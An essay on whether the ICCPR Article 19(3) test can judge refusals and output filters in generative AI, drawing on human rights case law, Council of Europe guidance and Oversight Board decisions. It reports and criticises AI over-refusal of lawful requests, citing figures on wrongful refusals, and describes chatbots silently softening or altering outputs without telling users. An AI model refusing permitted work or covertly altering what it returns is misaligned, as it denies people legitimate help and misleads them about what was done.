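# Can the ICCPR Article 19(3) test judge refusals and output filters in generative AI?

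## The three-part test and the ways a generator refuses

The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (ICCPR) is a 1966 United Nations treaty that commits states to respect basic freedoms. Its Article 19 protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict expression only if it meets what lawyers call the three-part test. The restriction must be based on law, serve one of a short list of aims, and go no further than that aim requires.

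Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video at a user's request, but they also refuse some requests. A chatbot may decline to write a joke about a religion, and an image generator may return an error message when asked for a nude. Human rights bodies have begun to assess these limits with standards that diplomats and judges developed for governments. Those standards may not fit, because a company usually sets the limits and sometimes nobody does.

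### What Article 19 protects

Article 19(1) gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, and the treaty allows no exception. Article 19(2) protects expression, meaning the "freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". The freedom applies across borders and to speech, writing, print, art and any other medium a person chooses.

Article 19(3) lets states restrict expression because expression carries "special duties and responsibilities". The restrictions "shall only be such as are provided by law and are necessary" for respect of the rights or reputations of others, or for the protection of national security, public order, public health or morals.

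Article 19(3) permits states to restrict expression, but Article 20 requires them to prohibit some of it by law, namely propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A law against incitement to hatred must still pass the three-part test, even though Article 20 requires it.

That last point comes from the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the standard interpretation of Article 19. Member states elect the Committee's eighteen experts, but the experts serve in their personal capacity. The Committee reads the right broadly to include images, objects of art, all forms of internet-based expression, and material that people may find deeply offensive. The treaty's duties fall on states, and what companies owe under it is a separate dispute.

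### What each part requires

Under the legality requirement, the UN Human Rights Committee accepts a norm as "law" only if the public has access to it and it is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct. The norm must also guide the officials who enforce it and must not give them "unfettered discretion". A statute that let a police chief ban any film the chief thought unsuitable would fail this requirement, even if the chief rarely used it. Religious and other customary law does not qualify. If someone challenges a restriction, the state must show its legal basis.

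The list of legitimate aims is closed. A state may not add its own, even one that would justify limiting another right in the treaty, and it may not adopt a measure for one purpose and then use it for another. But the listed aims are broad. The "rights" of others include any right in international human rights law, and "others" can mean an individual or the members of a religious or ethnic community. The UN Human Rights Committee has tried to limit how states use these aims. A government may not use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does no harm to security. A restriction that protects morals must draw on more than one social, philosophical or religious tradition. No aim on the list justifies silencing people who advocate multi-party democracy or human rights. Commercial advantage is not on the list, an omission that matters much more for companies than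 for governments.

Necessity and proportionality is the most demanding part. The measure must be capable of protecting the interest in question, be "the least intrusive instrument" among those that might do so, and restrict expression only in proportion to what it protects. Officials and courts must respect these limits each time they apply the law, even when the statute is well drafted. The state bears the burden of proof and must show the precise nature of the threat and "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat. The UN Human Rights Committee also refuses to grant a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights often leaves to national governments.

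A state can pass the three-part test when it restricts expression. In one Canadian case, a teacher had published material hostile to a religious community, and the authorities moved the teacher to a post outside the classroom to protect pupils of that faith. The UN Human Rights Committee considered this necessary.

### A ban on English signs

In *Ballantyne, Davidson and McIntyre v. Canada* (*Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989*, 1993), the UN Human Rights Committee applied all three parts of the test to an ordinary restriction. John Ballantyne, a painter, and Elizabeth Davidson, a designer, sold paintings and clothes in Quebec to mostly English-speaking customers. In July 1988 a provincial official notified Gordon McIntyre, an undertaker, that a sign reading "Kelly Funeral Home" broke the Charter of the French Language, and McIntyre took it down. On 15 December 1988 the Supreme Court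 of Canada held several sections of that Charter unconstitutional. A week later Quebec enacted Bill 178, which kept the French-only rule for outdoor signs and added a clause that shielded the rule from challenge under the free-expression guarantees of the Canadian and Quebec rights charters.

Quebec first argued that commercial advertising lies outside Article 19, but the UN Human Rights Committee held that the article covers commercial expression as well as news, ideas and works of art. The Committee also rejected Quebec's fallback argument that advertising deserves weaker protection than political expression, denying that some forms of expression may "suffer broader restrictions than others". This is slightly at odds with the Committee's later General Comment 34, which places a particularly high value on debate about political figures.

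Canada easily met the legality requirement. The statute required outdoor signs to be "solely in French", any shopkeeper could read it, and the UN Human Rights Committee accepted in half a sentence that the ban on other languages had a basis in law.

Whether the law had a legitimate aim was a harder question. Quebec wanted to preserve French on a continent where English dominates. The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned that the only "rights of others" at stake were those of Canada's francophone minority under Article 27 of the treaty, which protects a minority's use of its own language. It found that English shop signs threatened neither that right nor public order. One member, Birame Ndiaye, dissented, arguing that the purpose of Article 27 was the survival of linguistic minorities, so a state could restrict expression to secure it.

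The majority's second reason holds even if one accepts Ndiaye's view of the aim. Protecting French did not require a ban on English, because the law could have required signs in both languages. French would then have appeared on every shopfront, and McIntyre could have kept the old sign and added a line in French. The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 19(2) and called on Canada to amend the law.

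This analysis needs a text to read, a government with a stated reason, and a restriction definite enough to compare with a milder one. Quebec had supplied all three, but someone whose request to an image generator fails may have none of them.

### Where a request can fail

Suppose a user asks for a poster of a police officer striking a protester and gets nothing usable. The request could have failed in at least half a dozen places. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) helps locate them by dividing a generative system into a foundation layer, a tool layer and a product layer. The note is based on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional counterpart of Article 19 with a similar test.

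At the foundation layer, developers train a base model on a very large body of text or images. The model renders poorly anything that was rare in its training data. If the people who assembled the data removed violent photographs, the baton in the poster may come out as a smudge or a walking stick, even though no rule forbids depicting the police. The Council of Europe is more concerned with language at this layer. English is overrepresented in training data, so speakers of less-resourced languages have poorer access to good information through these systems.

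At the tool layer, developers turn the base model into one that follows instructions. Much of this work is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour they want. A model fine-tuned to refuse violent requests may well refuse the poster too, even though its developers weren't thinking of political posters. The Council of Europe also places filtering at this layer. An output filter is a separate program that checks a request or a finished output and can block it. Developers can tighten, loosen or remove a filter without retraining the model.

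The product layer is the app or website that people use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model or offers it to users, can add system instructions here, which are texts that it places ahead of each request and that users do not normally see. One of them might direct the model to avoid scenes of political conflict. Account rules also apply at this layer. Most providers publish a usage policy, a set of rules on what users may do with the model, and a provider may suspend someone who has broken it before, in which case the request for the poster fails before anyone has looked at it.

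Providers combine these checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model first screens the request against company policy, and a request that fails never reaches the image generator. A second model, trained for safety monitoring, then examines any images the user supplied and the finished picture. OpenAI can block that picture before the user sees it.

An added check can block requests that company policy allows. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives figures on this for an earlier system, the image generator that the company launched in March 2025. Outside testers tried to get round its safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test with two scores, one for avoiding output that breaks the policy and one for not refusing requests that the policy allows.

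| Safeguards in use | Avoids forbidden output | Does not refuse permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking of prompts and outputs | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 0.971 | 0.856 |

The extra safeguard raised the first score by 1.6 points and lowered the second by 8.5. The conversations came from people who were trying to break the system, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, judging which measure is least intrusive requires this kind of comparison, and an outsider could not have made it. The second score also misses some wrongful refusals because it is based on OpenAI's own policy. If the policy forbids a lawful and harmless request, refusing it does not count as wrongful.

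The output gives users little indication of which layer is responsible for a refusal. The system may refuse openly, with or without a reason, or it may answer evasively, as when a user asks a chatbot for a polemic and receives a few balanced generalities. An image generator may also alter a picture without saying so, for example by removing an officer's baton and showing the officer and a protester side by side. Each of these is a refusal in the sense that the model did not produce what the user asked for, but whether that restricts anyone's expression is debatable. Silent alteration is the hardest to reconcile with the legality requirement, because people cannot adjust to a rule or contest it if they do not know it has been applied. The Council of Europe observes that market concentration gives even technology experts and regulators a limited view of the product layer, and that there is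 a considerable gap in monitoring undue restrictions on expression.

### Who wanted the refusal

For the three-part test, the layer at which a restriction operates matters less than who required it. A state-ordered restriction is a refusal or filter required by a law or an official demand. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* gives the example of China, where mandatory risk assessments check for compliance with "core socialist values", so developers may have to censor expression that international law protects. A developer can carry out such an order at any layer, for example by pruning the training data or by filtering the output. In each case the state required the restriction, so the test applies to the state as usual.

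A company restriction is one the provider chose for its own reasons. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, the head of its model behaviour team explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was replacing blanket refusals in sensitive areas with a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm. OpenAI presented both approaches as its own policy, so although the rules had reasons behind them, they were not law in the sense of Article 19(3).

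An unintended refusal is one that no rule calls for. It arises from gaps in the training data or from plain error, and many cases of over-refusal, the refusal of lawful and harmless requests, are unintended. A later version of the guidance note, the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), warns that automated safeguards are particularly likely to harm expression when they lack human oversight and miss context, and gives art, parody and satire as examples. The errors may be large, judging by figures from social media moderation. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) cites a moderation system built on a language model that correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable content, and so wrongly flagged about one acceptable item in thirteen, but caught only 43.1% of violations.

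These origins are hard to separate in practice. The Global Network Initiative warns that a vague law with heavy penalties gives companies a reason to block more than the law requires. The extra blocking is by definition a company restriction, but the state's poor drafting caused it, and that drafting can be challenged under the test's legality requirement.

Error rates raise a similar difficulty. Wisniak explains that a filter tuned to catch nearly every violation will also block more legitimate material, and that sparing this material lets more violations through. The individual mistakes are unintended, and the legality test has little application to any one of them, since no rule called for it. But someone at the provider chooses the setting, and that choice has an aim and a drawback, so the necessity and proportionality tests can be applied to it.

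## Whether a refusal to generate restricts anyone's expression

The three-part test applies only when someone's right is restricted. Quebec's law had plainly stopped Gordon McIntyre from displaying an English sign, though Quebec denied that Article 19 covered advertising. It is much less clear whether a chatbot restricts anyone's expression when it declines to write a satirical poem. The user and the people who would have read the poem might have a complaint, but the provider might answer that declining is an exercise of its own freedom.

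### A right to ask and to receive

In October 2025 the officials who monitor free expression for the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which affirms that artificial intelligence cannot claim human rights. If a government bars a model from generating output about a minister, any right this violates belongs to someone other than the model.

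Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that the right at stake belongs to the user. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek and receive information of any kind, and does not require a human author. A person who asks a chatbot why mortgage rates rose is seeking information, and a person who reads the reply is receiving it, so the right covers AI outputs. If that person then shares the reply as part of their own speech, the right to impart information applies too. Aswad concludes that a government that restricts outputs is restricting people, and must meet the same conditions as for any other limit on expression. Aswad also draws on global standards of corporate conduct to argue that companies providing "general-purpose" generative AI should respect freedom of expression in their operations.

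The part about governments is hard to fault. In *Speech without a Speaker* (2025), Marco Bassini reaches a similar conclusion about Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, citing *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015). Turkey had blocked all of YouTube to stop people from seeing ten webpages. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that law professors who used the site were victims, although the order was not aimed at them, and found that the block violated Article 10. A state that ordered providers to filter out satire would be in much the same position as Turkey.

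The argument is weaker when extended from governments to companies. Turkey blocked access to videos that YouTube was willing to show. When a provider refuses to write a poem, the source itself is declining, and no third party is blocking the user's access to it. In Bassini's account, when the European Court has spoken of a duty to supply reliable information, the state has owed that duty, through public broadcasting or official records.

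The joint declaration also does not address whether a refusal to generate something is a restriction. The four officials hold states to the three-part test and warn them against suppressing political commentary and satire. They ask companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles, adopt clear policies that people can find, and apply them consistently. They also want companies to offer appeals against content decisions, but that recommendation concerns moderation, curation and advertising.

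### The Council of Europe's four criteria

The Council of Europe starts from the finished output. Its 2026 guidance note observes that the European Court has not yet ruled on generative AI, and that people still debate whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression. The note suggests four criteria for deciding:

- whether an individual directed the expression, or a partly or fully automated system produced it;
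- what technical and design choices the developers made at each layer, why they made them, and how those choices affect freedom of expression;
- the substance of what the human being is conveying, given that the output draws on the prompt and on earlier expression in the training data;
- how closely the output reflects the user's original intent, or how far it transforms or departs from it.

A user might give a chatbot a target, a grievance and two jokes, and ask it to turn them into rhyming couplets. The resulting poem has a strong claim to protection because the user decided to make it and supplied its substance, and the verses follow the user's intent. A poem generated from the prompt "something funny about politics" has a weaker claim. Verses that an automated agent posts all day without anyone reading them have the weakest.

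These criteria are meant for examining an output, and a refusal produces none, but they can still help. The more of the poem the user has already put into the request, the more a refusal interferes with something that was already theirs. The design criterion also applies directly to refusals, because filters are among the choices developers make. Elsewhere in the note, the Council of Europe warns that filters and guardrails can become undue influence or, at worst, censorship if developers do not design them proportionately. This warning concerns systems, so it would be a stretch to read it as a finding that each refusal restricts someone.

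### The ghostwriter who declines

A ghostwriter who turns down a commission for a poem mocking a minister silences nobody, because the customer can still write the poem or hire someone else, and publish the result anywhere that will take it. A publisher who rejects a manuscript leaves its author just as free. Neither the customer nor the author is worse off than if the ghostwriter or publisher had never existed. In *Ballantyne*, by contrast, Quebec's law made McIntyre's "Kelly Funeral Home" sign illegal whoever painted it. If a sign painter had simply refused to letter it, McIntyre could have gone to another painter.

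Treating every refusal as a restriction would also have absurd results. Illustrators, printers and editors turn down work every day, often because they dislike it. They would have to justify each refusal with a published rule, an aim listed in Article 19(3), and proof that no milder response would do. If they could not, a doctrine meant to protect expression would force them to produce work they had declined.

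Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, make a version of this argument about AI under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. They hold that the outputs of large general models are not speech, because nobody intends the message, and that users therefore have no speech right to receive them. They treat what users do with an output differently, comparing it to the black armbands that protesters wore against the Vietnam War, where the First Amendment protected wearing the cloth but not manufacturing it. They add that nobody has a free-speech right to the best or easiest tool for speaking, such as a laptop instead of a stone and chisel.

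Atkinson and colleagues direct most of this argument at limits on government power, where it fits Article 19 badly. The treaty protects people who receive information, whatever its author intended, and it lets them choose their medium. A state that banned laptops to stop people writing would have to justify the ban. But the point about tools doesn't depend on the point about intent, and it still holds against a company, because the freedom to choose a medium does not oblige anyone to provide one.

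### Where the comparison breaks down

Chatbot users may have fewer alternatives than a ghostwriter's customer, who can go elsewhere. *In Geneva the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that generative AI reaches more than a billion people and that looking for information became its leading use in 2025 across six countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. Many people also read AI-written summaries above their search results without having chosen to use a chatbot. According to the Council of Europe, this market concentrates because large companies have more data on how people use their products, which helps them improve those products and attract more users. Irene Khan, the UN official among the four behind the joint declaration, warned in a 2026 report that a small group of governments, platforms and AI companies increasingly shapes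 the information environment, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of 'Crisis of Expression'*. An opinion piece republished in 2024 by the technology magazine Stuff concedes that human rights law does not bind AI providers and that they may adopt restrictive policies, but argues that their market power sets them apart from other companies.

However, a service can reach many people without their depending on it. A billion users can be spread over competing services, and someone whose poem one chatbot refuses can try another within a minute or write it themselves. Dependence is more serious for people who can't easily do either. The Council of Europe notes that generative AI lowers barriers of language, style and technical skill, and that it can particularly help people with disabilities. Users who cannot write fluently without the tool can't easily write the refused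 text themselves.

European law gives some support to the view that a private refusal can restrict expression. The Council of Europe notes that states must sometimes protect expression even in relations between private individuals. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden*, a Swedish court had allowed a landlord to evict a family of Iraqi origin over a satellite dish they used to watch television in Arabic and Farsi. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, although the landlord was a private party and the family could still have read newspapers. Bassini cites the case to show that the right to receive information can extend to culture and entertainment. But the landlord had interfered with equipment the family already had. A chatbot that declines to write a poem is more like a broadcaster that declines to make a programme for the family, and the judgment does not extend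 to that situation.

A model's refusals also affect more people than a ghostwriter's. A ghostwriter's refusals affect that ghostwriter's customers, whereas companies build many products on the same model. If its developers have trained the model to avoid mocking ministers, each of those products may avoid it too, and a user who switches apps may meet the same model under a different name. The Council of Europe worries that fine-tuning and guardrails can push certain ideas into the mainstream, and that large-scale use can then make expression more uniform. This harms readers at least as much as users, since readers lose satire they never knew someone had tried to write. How much they lose depends on whether competing models refuse the same things, which researchers have to measure.

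Some refusals are invisible to the user. A ghostwriter who declines a job says so, and the customer goes elsewhere. A chatbot asked for a poem criticizing a government may instead return a mild one about how difficult it is to govern. The user may assume that the chatbot can't do better, and so see no reason to try a competing service. After testing ten commercial models, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raises this concern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), writing that users may be suffering infringements of free speech "by proxy, with limited transparency".

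The best answer to the ghostwriter objection is that a provider may conceal its refusal. This answer holds even in a competitive market, because a provider with one per cent of users can mislead them as thoroughly as one with ninety. But it supports only a complaint about hiding the refusal, and the provider could fix most of that by refusing openly. In extreme cases, concealment might also raise a different issue under Article 19, because the joint declaration treats manipulation without consent as an intrusion on the absolute right to form opinions. If a provider secretly softened political answers to change what people think, which is far more serious than supplying one weak poem, no aim listed in Article 19(3) could excuse it.

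### One poem, two chatbots

Suppose a user wants a satirical poem about a finance minister who promised cheaper mortgages but made them more expensive. The user asks a general chatbot and then the customer-service bot on a bank's website, and both decline.

The bank has not restricted anyone's expression. It offered help with accounts and cards, and its bot would also have declined to write a sonnet about spring. Asking the bot for a poem is like asking a bank teller for one. Even the ghostwriter comparison is too generous to the user, because a ghostwriter offers to write things. The Council of Europe's design criterion supports the same conclusion, since the bank presumably keeps its bot on topic to save money and avoid mistakes, reasons unrelated to the minister. Aswad's limit to general-purpose services therefore seems right.

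The provider of a general chatbot invites the public to ask for almost any kind of text. If the chatbot writes comic verse about other subjects but refuses to mock a minister, it singles out that subject. If it would mock the leader of the opposition, it also favours one side. The user can still write the poem themselves, so a single open refusal is at most a slight burden on expression. A consistent pattern of refusals across a widely used service is a heavier burden, especially if the provider hides it. It is then reasonable to expect the provider to give a reason, and to use the three-part test to judge whether that reason is good enough.

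The type of bot does not settle every case. If the bank's bot writes limericks for birthdays and refuses only those about the minister, its purpose no longer explains the refusal. If the government has ordered banks to block jokes about ministers, the test applies to the government, whatever the bot is for. Many services fall between the two types, such as a writing assistant inside a word processor or the summary at the top of a page of search results. For these, it helps to ask whether the refusal follows from what the service offers to do or singles out a subject within it. Limited purpose is a weak explanation if a writing assistant corrects the grammar of every political essay except those about one president.

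### The provider's own freedom

Providers can also argue that refusing is itself a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court found that social media platforms make expressive choices protected by the First Amendment when they decide which posts to display and in what order. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that once courts treat moderation, including the refusal of content, as editorial judgment, laws that compel or prohibit it presumptively violate the First Amendment. Mei regards this as a loss, arguing that since the 1970s the Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of whoever edits it, and that this shift may separate the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. Mei writes mainly about platforms, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a chatbot that declines to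 write something.

It is also disputed whether the provider has any speech to claim. Atkinson and colleagues argue that developers are not the speakers because they do not intend any particular message, cannot predict what a model will produce, and disown the results. Google, for example, states that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. Such a disclaimer makes it hard for a company to claim the model's output as its own speech.

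A provider's claim to expressive freedom may be stronger for its model's refusals than for its outputs. The same authors acknowledge that developers make "opinionated decisions" about which queries to refuse. If a provider's staff decided that their model should not ridicule heads of state, that decision would express a view more clearly than any poem the model might have written. The claim fails for unintended refusals, because they express nobody's judgment.

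Bassini thinks looking for a speaker is a mistake. The output of machine-learning systems departs from what their programmers put in, so attributing it to the programmers solves little, and a listener's right to receive information is enough to bring the output within constitutional coverage. Bassini quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that for a reader, a government that censors a political novel written by an algorithm is as troubling as one that censors Tolstoy. Bassini distinguishes coverage, which means that the state must justify a restriction, from protection, which means that the restriction fails. A state could therefore still forbid defamatory outputs or ban chatbots from school examinations if it had good enough reasons.

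This approach protects users against governments without giving rights to models, and it leaves the provider's own claim to each jurisdiction's law. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech" without specifying who holds that freedom, which makes it easy for American courts to include corporations. The European Convention gives the right to "everyone", and the European Court has extended it to companies, particularly in the media. Article 19 of the ICCPR also refers to "everyone", but the UN Human Rights Committee hears complaints only from individuals, so a provider would be in a weaker position there than before American courts or the European Court.

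Even a strong right to refuse would be a right against the state. A law ordering chatbots to write satire on demand would restrict the provider's expression, if the provider has any, and would itself have to pass the three-part test. But the right to refuse would not imply that the provider owes its users no explanation. Similarly, a newspaper may reject any letter, but readers may still ask whether it rejects letters from only one party.

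Lawmakers can also require a company to consider users' expression without dictating what it publishes. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges online services to consider the rights of everyone involved, including freedom of expression, when they enforce their terms. Bassini concludes that the Act's drafters did not have generative AI in mind and did not mean it to govern what these systems create, although a passage in the EU's later AI Act may leave room to include some of them. If courts applied the Digital Services Act to a general chatbot, its provider would have to weigh the user's interest in the poem about the minister before refusing to write it, but could still refuse.

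## Meta's Oversight Board: the test applied to a company

Only states are parties to the ICCPR, so a chatbot's provider cannot breach Article 19 by refusing to write a poem. Some institutions have tried to hold companies to the three-part test anyway, including the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Meta (formerly Facebook) to remove posts or leave them up. Only some of the Board's experience applies to AI, because a social network removes things people have already written, while a generator declines to make something new.

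### What the treaty asks of states and the UN asks of companies

The ICCPR affects companies indirectly. In paragraph 7 of General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. A state must therefore act against a gang that threatens an editor. It is much less clear whether a state must act against a company that declines to draw a cartoon, because the paragraph doesn't specify how far the right applies between private parties.

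Under Principle 1 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a state may breach its own obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies, but it is not automatically responsible for the abuse itself.

The UN Guiding Principles also set out what companies should do. *But Facebook's Not a Country* (Benesch, 2020) recounts that the UN had earlier commissioned a proposal to make human rights obligations compulsory for corporations, but never adopted it. The Secretary-General then appointed John Ruggie, a professor, who spent six years in discussions and produced the softer Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They create no new obligations in international law, but say that companies "should" avoid infringing human rights and address the harm they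 are involved in, whatever their size or sector.

Principle 13 covers a company's omissions as well as its actions. An AI provider's refusal is an omission, so the provider cannot excuse it merely by saying that it did nothing. Someone would still have to show that the omission harmed a right.

Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on how it is involved. Suppose a news app will not summarise criticism of a president:

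- If the provider trained the underlying model to avoid such criticism, it caused the problem and should stop.
- If the provider sold the app's publisher a setting that suppresses political criticism, and the publisher switched it on, the provider contributed. It should end its contribution and use whatever leverage it has over the publisher.
- If the publisher added the block to an otherwise willing model, the provider is only linked to the harm through a business relationship. It should still use its leverage, perhaps through its contract terms, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

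Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law wherever they operate, but when local law conflicts with human rights, they should honour those rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate their efforts. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) advises AI companies to assess each government demand for legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, and to challenge or limit demands that fail. This is the easiest use of the three-part test for a company, because it is judging a state's restriction rather than its own.

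### Kaye's proposal

In *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that social media companies should write human rights principles into their terms of service. The Article 19(3) test, with "the same standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy" that bind states, would then guide their decisions about content. The alternatives seemed worse, because companies' own standards rested on vague claims about what their communities wanted, and no single country's law suits a service with users all over the world. Kaye also expected that following similar rules themselves would put companies in a stronger position to resist censorship.

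In his report, Kaye gave fairly concrete advice on two parts of the test. For legality, companies should explain their rules in detail, with real cases or extensive hypothetical ones. For necessity, they should publish data on enforcement and explain when they use milder measures, such as warnings or age restrictions. Kaye said much less about which aims a company may pursue. He rejected companies' "own private interests" as a standard, and noted that companies need not permit expression that undermines other people's rights or a state's ability to protect national security and public order.

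Kaye also wanted an independent "social media council" to hear complaints across the industry, much as press councils do for newspapers. The Oversight Board reviews only Meta's decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its recommendations.

### A post about a prisoner

Abdullah Öcalan co-founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that the United States, the European Union and Turkey had designated as terrorist. Turkey had held him on the prison island of Imrali since 1999. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and wrote that it was time to talk about ending his isolation. The user suggested hunger strikes, protests, legal action, reading groups and memes, but did not mention the PKK, endorse violence or call for Öcalan's release.

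Facebook's systems flagged the post, and on 12 February a moderator removed it as a call to support a dangerous individual. When the user appealed, Facebook replied that it did not have enough reviewers because of the pandemic, but a second moderator did review the post and agreed with the first.

The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. In *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding the Support of Abdullah Öcalan* (2021), Facebook announced that it had restored the post because it had not properly applied an existing policy. The Board's *Öcalan's isolation* decision, from the same year, describes a much larger failure. In 2017, partly because of concern about Öcalan, Facebook had written internal guidance that allowed people to discuss how a state treats a listed prisoner. In 2018 it failed to move this guidance to a new review system, and moderators worked without it for three years.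 Facebook discovered the loss only while preparing its explanation for the Board.

**Legality.** The Oversight Board examined whether Facebook's rules were clear and accessible. Facebook banned "support" for anyone on its list, but at the time of the removal it had not publicly defined the word. Moderators had a confidential definition, covering calls for action that would further a listed organisation or its cause. They should also have had the exception for prison conditions, which was confidential too. Facebook published definitions in June 2021 but still left out the exceptions because it feared that users would exploit more detailed rules. The Board had some sympathy with this concern but found it "unacceptable" to hide key limits on what counted as support.

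The lost guidance shows why the Board was right. Publishing rules usually matters because it gives people fair warning. Here it would also have protected Facebook from its own mistake, because any user could have quoted the exception in an appeal, and some would surely have noticed when moderators stopped applying it.

Facebook had added Öcalan to its list because the United States had designated the PKK as a terrorist organisation. One government's judgment therefore affected what users worldwide could say about him, even though the restriction was Facebook's own and no government had to order the post's removal. ARTICLE 19 (2021), a free-expression organisation, told the Board that "political horse-trading" shapes such lists, that companies should use only the UN's list if they need one, and that even this should not prevent legitimate debate.

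The Board spent two short paragraphs on **legitimate aim**. Facebook did not claim that the removal served any aim, because it now called the removal an error. The Board instead considered the policy's aim, which was to prevent "real-world harm". Article 19(3) does not list that aim, but in an earlier case the Board had accepted Facebook's argument that the policy protected the rights of others. It did not examine the point again, though it recommended that Facebook specify the harms in more detail.

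**Necessity and proportionality.** The Board found no intent to incite violence and no likelihood that the post would cause harm. Removing it therefore protected nobody, so the Board did not need to consider whether a warning label would have been enough. The Board attributed the removal to the breadth of the word "support" and the missing guidance. Facebook had already conceded most of this by restoring the post.

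The Board also considered the right to a remedy under Article 2 of the ICCPR, which has a counterpart in the UN Guiding Principles. Facebook restored the user's post after ten weeks. It probably did not restore other users' posts, because it said it could not determine how many it had removed while the guidance was missing. The Board concluded that Facebook was failing to respect this right.

### What replaces the law, the legislature and the court

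To apply a test for states to Facebook, the Board had to find a company equivalent for each public institution.

| In a state | At Facebook in 2021 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A law | Public rules, plus confidential guidance for moderators | The company can rewrite the rules when it likes, and did so during the case |
| A legislature | Managers and a policy team | Users do not elect them, and they decide whether to consult the public |
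| A court | A second moderator, then the Oversight Board | The Board can restore a post but cannot force the company to change a rule |
| An aim listed in Article 19(3) | Preventing "real-world harm" | Someone has to translate the company's aim into a listed one |

Legality requires that people can know what is forbidden, and a company's published rules can serve that purpose in place of a law. It also concerns how a rule is made. According to Kaye, states must adopt restrictions through regular legal processes, generally with oversight by independent judges. The Board asked only whether the rules were clear and accessible. It could hardly have asked for more, since companies don't make their terms of service through a legislature. A company can therefore pass the Board's version of the test without showing that it had any authority to make its rules.

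The Board is also a weaker check than a court. It asked Facebook for error rates on the rules about praise and support. Facebook did not collect them for individual rules, and it withheld the breakdown it did have, saying the Board did not reasonably need it. A court could have ordered the company to hand it over. The Board's rules also prevent it from reviewing posts that the company removes to comply with local law, which are the cases for which diplomats wrote the three-part test. If a government instead persuades the company that a post breaks the company's own rules, the Board can review the removal, but in 2021 neither the Board nor the user would have learned of the government's involvement.

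### The scholarly dispute

Companies can apply human rights treaties even if those treaties bind only states, because a company can adopt a standard that it is not legally required to follow. Facebook had done so in March 2021, when it announced a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles. Tech Policy Press' *The Limits of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* calls the opposing argument, that companies cannot apply treaties that bind only states, the "legal impossibility" argument. It contrasts this with the view that everyone must respect human rights and that treaties spell out additional duties for states.

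Benesch accepts that companies can use human rights law but argues that someone must reinterpret it first. Benesch writes that Facebook regulates more human communication than any government, and that much public debate and even government business takes place on social media. Benesch argues that companies with so much power should comply with human rights law, not just respect it. They could still adopt different rules, because the ICCPR requires restrictions only on propaganda for war and incitement to hatred. But some of the law makes no sense for a company, such as the provision that lets states restrict expression to protect national security, because a company has no national security to protect.

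Benesch's point about national security is correct, though it may not matter much in practice. A company that removes an armed group's recruitment video can say it is protecting the people the group would attack, and protecting the rights of others is a legitimate aim under Article 19(3). Kaye would also let companies consider a state's security interests.

Profit is harder to fit into the test because it is not one of the aims listed in Article 19(3). Benesch cites a 2018 article in which Evelyn Aswad argued that companies put profit first and perhaps cannot be expected to do otherwise, though Aswad still firmly supported using human rights law. Benesch replies that lawmakers have required other industries to make some decisions in the public interest.

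The legal scholar evelyn douek makes the most thorough criticism in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), arguing that human rights law is too unsettled to tell companies what to do in the cases where they most need help. Aswad had argued that companies should follow international rather than regional instruments. But according to douek, the international texts are so general that companies need regional case law to fill the gaps, and regional bodies disagree. For example, the European Union's highest court has held that filters that block posts on upload are sometimes lawful and may even be required, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids such prior restraint. Barrie Sander (2020) also found that the available guidance is not always clear or consistent.

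If the law is this flexible and nobody can enforce it, companies risk little by endorsing it. The same article compares this to "bluewashing", in which firms wrap themselves in the UN's blue flag to distract from a poor record. Its author still thinks human rights law may be the least bad option, since the alternatives are a company's own preferences or the law of one country.

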